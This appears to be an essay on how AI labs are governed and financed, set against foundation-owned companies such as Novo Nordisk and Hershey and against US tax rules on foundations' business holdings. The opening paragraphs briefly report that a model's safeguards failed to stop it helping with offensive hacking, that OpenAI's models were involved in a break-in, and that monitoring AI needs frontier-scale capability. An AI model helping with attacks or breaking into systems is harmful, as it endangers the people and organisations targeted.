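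A lab that follows the frontier needn't publish its weights, and a safety mission gives it some reason not to. Once a developer releases weights, nobody can withdraw them, and users can remove the safeguards. When British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend against the break-in by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But a mission-driven lab that follows the leaders and releases everything could help attackers as well as researchers, and would give defenders less time to prepare.

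The other main argument for being at the frontier, made in OpenAI's charter, is that it brings influence. This argument has some merit. When Hassabis called for a US standards body for frontier labs in 2026, people listened partly because he had led such a lab. But Bengio has a large public audience without a frontier model, and DeepMind's founders, who had both a leading lab and Google's money, could not keep an ethics board that was independent of Google. Being at the frontier gives influence to the people who control the lab, and they may not be the people who care most about its mission.

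Only a frontier developer can decide how a leading model is trained and when to release it. A lab whose mission is to make that decision well or to set an example therefore has to be at the frontier and find the money for it. Understanding models, testing them or warning the public requires access to frontier models, but building one is a very expensive way to get it. Governments could require developers to give outside researchers more access at a small fraction of the cost of a rival lab.

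LawZero falls somewhere between the two. Bengio planned to start with open models, but he told The Guardian in June 2025 that a monitoring AI must be at least as smart as the AI it monitors. A lab can demonstrate the method with tens of millions of dollars. Guarding the best models in use would require training the monitor on a scale similar to theirs, and Bengio hopes a successful demonstration will persuade donors, governments or the AI companies to pay for that.

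## Large companies controlled by foundations outside AI

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, sells shares to the public, but a charitable foundation holds most of the votes. Such arrangements are common in northern Europe and much older than any AI lab. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts about 400 Danish foundations that own companies, and puts their share of the country's private business at a tenth. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, list examples elsewhere, including Bosch in Germany, Rolex in Switzerland, Tata in India and Hershey in the United States.

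### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation keeps control

The Novo Nordisk Foundation wholly owns Novo Holdings, an investment company that holds the foundation's shares in Novo Nordisk. According to Novo Holdings' *Our organisational structure*, the stake is 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes.

The two percentages differ because Novo Nordisk has two classes of stock. Each A share carries 100 votes and each B share carries 10, though both represent the same amount of capital. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, which do not trade on the stock market. Public investors buy B shares, and Novo Holdings also owned about 178 million B shares in November 2024, according to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*.

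The foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares. It must also keep control of a second listed company, Novonesis, where it has 25.5% of the shares and 63.4% of the votes.

Most decisions at Novo Nordisk's general meetings need only a simple majority of votes, so the foundation can pass them alone. Changing the company's articles takes two-thirds of both the votes cast and the capital represented at the meeting, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. With 28.1% of the capital, the foundation would need the support of a little over half of the other shares if all shareholders took part. Public investors can therefore block changes to the articles that would hurt them, even though they can't choose the board.

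The Novo Nordisk Foundation's board is less independent of the company it controls than critics of OpenAI suggest. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that these critics contrast OpenAI's overlapping boards with the foundation's "fully independent board". In November 2025 the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of Novo Nordisk, after the foundation and the company's previous board disagreed over how many directors to replace.

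### How many shares Novo Nordisk could sell

If Novo Nordisk sells new B shares to the public, the foundation's share of the votes falls. Let F be the foundation's votes, T the total votes today and n the number of new B shares, each with 10 votes. The foundation keeps its majority as long as F is more than half of T + 10n, which means:

n < (2F − T) / 10

Novo Nordisk's *Shares and Voting rights per 21 October 2025* (2025) lists 141.4 billion votes in total, of which 107.5 billion belong to the A shares, all held by the foundation. The foundation's B shares add about 1.8 billion votes, bringing its total to about 109.3 billion. The company could therefore issue about 7.7 billion new B shares to other investors, at 10 votes each, before the foundation lost its majority. Novo Nordisk currently has 4.465 billion shares.

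| New B shares, compared with all existing shares | Foundation's share of capital | Foundation's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 77.3% |
| 50% | 18.7% | 66.7% |
| 100% | 14.0% | 58.7% |
| 173% (the limit) | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| 200% | 9.3% | 47.4% |

If every share had one vote, the foundation would already be in the minority. With two classes of shares, it could keep a majority of the votes with about a tenth of the capital. Even after losing that majority, it would probably keep practical control for some time, since many small shareholders never vote. The same calculation for Novonesis gives a limit of about 55% of its existing shares, because the foundation starts with a smaller majority there.

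In early July 2026, B shares cost about 327 Danish kroner each. At that price, selling 7.7 billion of them would raise 2.5 trillion kroner, or roughly $400 billion, nearly three times what Anthropic had raised from investors by then. Buyers probably wouldn't pay full price for so much new stock, but the foundation's need to keep its majority is clearly not what limits Novo Nordisk's fundraising.

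The company uses almost none of this room. At the 2026 annual meeting, shareholders renewed the board's authority to issue new shares worth up to 10% of the capital. Meanwhile, Novo Nordisk (2026) was buying back its own shares, and expected to spend up to 15 billion kroner on them in the twelve months from February. It was returning cash to its shareholders, so it did not have to negotiate with them for more.

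### What the research on foundation-owned companies found

Steen Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, has led much of the research on these companies. In a 2018 study, he and his colleagues used Danish data to compare foundations with other types of owner. Foundations kept their companies for longer. Foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, had less debt, and were more likely to survive. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in areas such as finance and investment.

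IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* compares foundation-owned, family-owned and investor-owned companies in 28 countries. It reports that the foundation-owned companies remained financially competitive and scored about 8 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. This fits the idea that foundations make companies behave better, but ESG ratings depend heavily on what companies publish about their own policies.

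Selection could explain much of these results. Founders who have no heirs or want to keep their company independent give it to a foundation after it has succeeded, so companies that fail early never become foundation-owned. A foundation-owned company is therefore likely to be older, larger and more profitable than a typical company before the foundation has done anything. Comparing it with companies of the same age, size and industry helps, but can't remove differences that researchers don't observe, such as how cautious the founder was.

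This problem affects some findings more than others. Stable ownership follows almost directly from the rules, since a foundation that may not sell its shares will still own them in twenty years. A controlling foundation can influence debt and management turnover, but the company may already have been cautious before the foundation took over. The survival result is the weakest evidence of the foundation's own effect, because strong companies tend to survive under any owner. In addition, if researchers count a takeover as the end of a company, companies that nobody can buy will seem to last longer.

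Low debt probably improves survival, but a company that borrows little and seldom sells shares has less money for rapid expansion. It may last for a century and still fall behind faster-growing competitors.

Foundations also paid for some of this research. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in a 2019 *Corrigendum* that their project had grants from nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The original article had not mentioned these grants. Independent researchers should repeat the work, although the funding doesn't make the results wrong. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes an international database that will match foundation-owned companies with similar ones. This should allow a better comparison, but the project is also funded by a foundation that controls a company.

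### Hershey's attempted sale in 2002

A charity can also decide it would rather have money than control. The Milton Hershey School Trust, which supports a residential school for needy children in Pennsylvania, has long controlled the Hershey Company. By 2002 the trust's Hershey stock was worth $4.7 billion, a little over half of its assets. That July, the trustees announced they would sell their controlling stake and spread the money over other investments.

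Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the proposed sale, according to *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008). Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because he thought it would harm the local community. He asked the state's Orphans' Court, which oversees charitable trusts, to require court approval for the sale, and then won a preliminary injunction. The trustees soon abandoned the sale, and the shares fell to $65.

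Klick and Sitkoff estimated how much of these movements the wider market did not explain. Harvard Law School's *When sweet charity became bittersweet* reports that they found a gain of over 25% when the trustees announced the sale and a loss of nearly 12% when the trustees cancelled it. They concluded that the intervention had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, and argued that it preserved about $850 million in "agency costs", the losses that arise when the people who run an organization do not fully serve those it exists for.

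The share price is good evidence that investors expected Hershey to be worth more under another owner, but weaker evidence that society lost $2.7 billion. A buyer might have paid extra because it planned to close factories, in which case some of the shareholders' gain would have been the town's loss. Fisher's defenders could say that he was protecting people whose interests the share price doesn't reflect.

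But the trust was not set up to help those people. Fisher argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls this claim novel and contrary to basic trust law. It adds that Milton Hershey had himself considered selling the company more than once, and always meant his wealth to go first to the children. On this view, an elected official kept a charity in control of a company for reasons that had little to do with the charity's purpose.

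Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, its nonprofit would similarly have given up control and kept financial assets, and attorneys general again pressed for a different outcome. But OpenAI's nonprofit needs control much more than the Hershey trust does. The trust can educate children with money from any source, so selling the chocolate company might have served its mission well. OpenAI's mission concerns how AI is developed, and a nonprofit that sells control of an AI lab loses its most direct way of pursuing that mission.

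Unlike the Hershey trustees, the OpenAI Foundation does not have to choose between diversifying and keeping control, because it could sell its ordinary shares and keep its Class N stock. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the EyesOnOpenAI coalition planned to push the foundation to diversify in case the AI boom ends badly.

In the 1990s, nonprofit health insurers in California could become for-profit companies only after setting aside their charitable assets for new foundations, such as the California Endowment. Each foundation had separate governance from the insurer. This protected the money and the foundation's independence, but left the foundation no say in how the insurer treated patients.

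### The US limit on foundations' business holdings

US tax law discourages American foundations from copying Novo Nordisk's ownership structure. In 1969 Congress set out to stop wealthy people from keeping control of a business by giving it to a foundation they controlled. The IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined* explains that a private foundation can generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit also counts shares held by "disqualified persons", including the foundation's managers, large donors and their families. If they own 8%, the foundation may own 12%.

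A foundation that exceeds the limit must pay a tax of 10% of the value of the excess. If it has not sold enough by a deadline, the U.S. Code's *Taxes on excess business holdings* imposes a further tax of 200% of the remaining excess, so keeping the shares costs more than giving them away.

The exceptions offer little help to a foundation that wants both control and investors:

- A foundation and its insiders may own up to 35% if unrelated people have effective control of the company. The IRS concluded in one case that unrelated shareholders with no agreement on how to vote did not have it.
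- A foundation that receives shares as a gift usually has five years to sell the excess, and the IRS can extend this by another five.
- Foundations that already held companies in 1969 got long transition periods, some of which ran into the 1980s.
- A newer exception lets a foundation keep a company that it owns completely. Adler & Colvin's *Excess Business Holdings and 4943(g)*, by a law firm that advises nonprofits, describes it as narrow and its conditions as stringent.

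A foundation can hold more than 20% of a company indefinitely if other people control the company or if the foundation is the only shareholder. Neither exception covers a foundation that controls a company with outside shareholders.

The limit does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because, as Aprill concludes, it is still a public charity. Suppose it were instead a private foundation, its 26% stake counted as its only voting stock, and its insiders owned no stock. The excess would be 6% of the company, or $30 billion at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. The first tax would be $3 billion and the second $60 billion. The bill could be larger, because the limit applies to voting stock and the Foundation's Class N shares let it choose the whole board.

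The status of OpenAI's nonprofit depends partly on where its income comes from. Under one common test, a charity must get at least a third of its support over five years from the public or government. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports $7.7 million of public support out of $8.9 million in total support, or 87%. Nearly all the rest, about $1.2 million, was interest and similar income. If that income had exceeded about $15.4 million, public support would have fallen below a third.

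Dividends count as investment income on this test, but gains from selling shares do not. A dividend of 0.1% on a $130 billion stake would be $130 million, so the Foundation has a tax reason to pay for grants by selling shares rather than by collecting dividends. It might also qualify in other ways, since charities with as little as 10% public support can sometimes pass a looser test.

### What carries over to AI labs

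Investors have bought Novo Nordisk's B shares for decades although they can't outvote the foundation, and American investors trade shares in Hershey on similar terms. OpenAI is therefore less unusual than Bracy and Aguilar suggest when they warn that it would be the first charity of its type to list a company it controls. They are right, however, that OpenAI's competitors don't have a charity in control.

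OpenAI's March 2026 funding round sold about 14% of the company. If a lab had Novo Nordisk's share structure, its foundation would keep a majority of the votes through six rounds of that size and lose it in the seventh. OpenAI's Class N stock and Anthropic's Class F share are even harder to dilute, because their power stays the same no matter how many ordinary shares the labs sell.

Foundation-owned companies are a less encouraging precedent for financing, because most grew mainly from their own profits, over far longer periods than AI labs allow themselves. Novo Nordisk's roots, for example, go back to insulin makers of the 1920s. The Danish ones also tend to borrow little. A frontier lab has to keep raising money from investors, who can set conditions each time, as OpenAI's did in 2024. Good voting rules do not prevent this, because a lab can run out of money even if its board wins every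 vote.

The companies also differ in how much they would keep if staff quit over a disagreement with the board. If Novo Nordisk's managers resigned together, the company would still have its factories and patents. OpenAI would have kept much less in November 2023, when most of its staff were ready to leave for Microsoft.

The most important difference between the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation may be their purpose. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists partly to give its companies a stable basis for their business and research, and partly to support science and humanitarian work. A successful drug serves both aims, and outside regulators decide whether it is safe enough to sell. The OpenAI Foundation may have to stop a profitable model when no regulator requires it, and lose money for its own grants by doing so. The Danish research measures whether foundations are patient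 owners, but an owner can be patient about profits without ever having turned any down for its mission.
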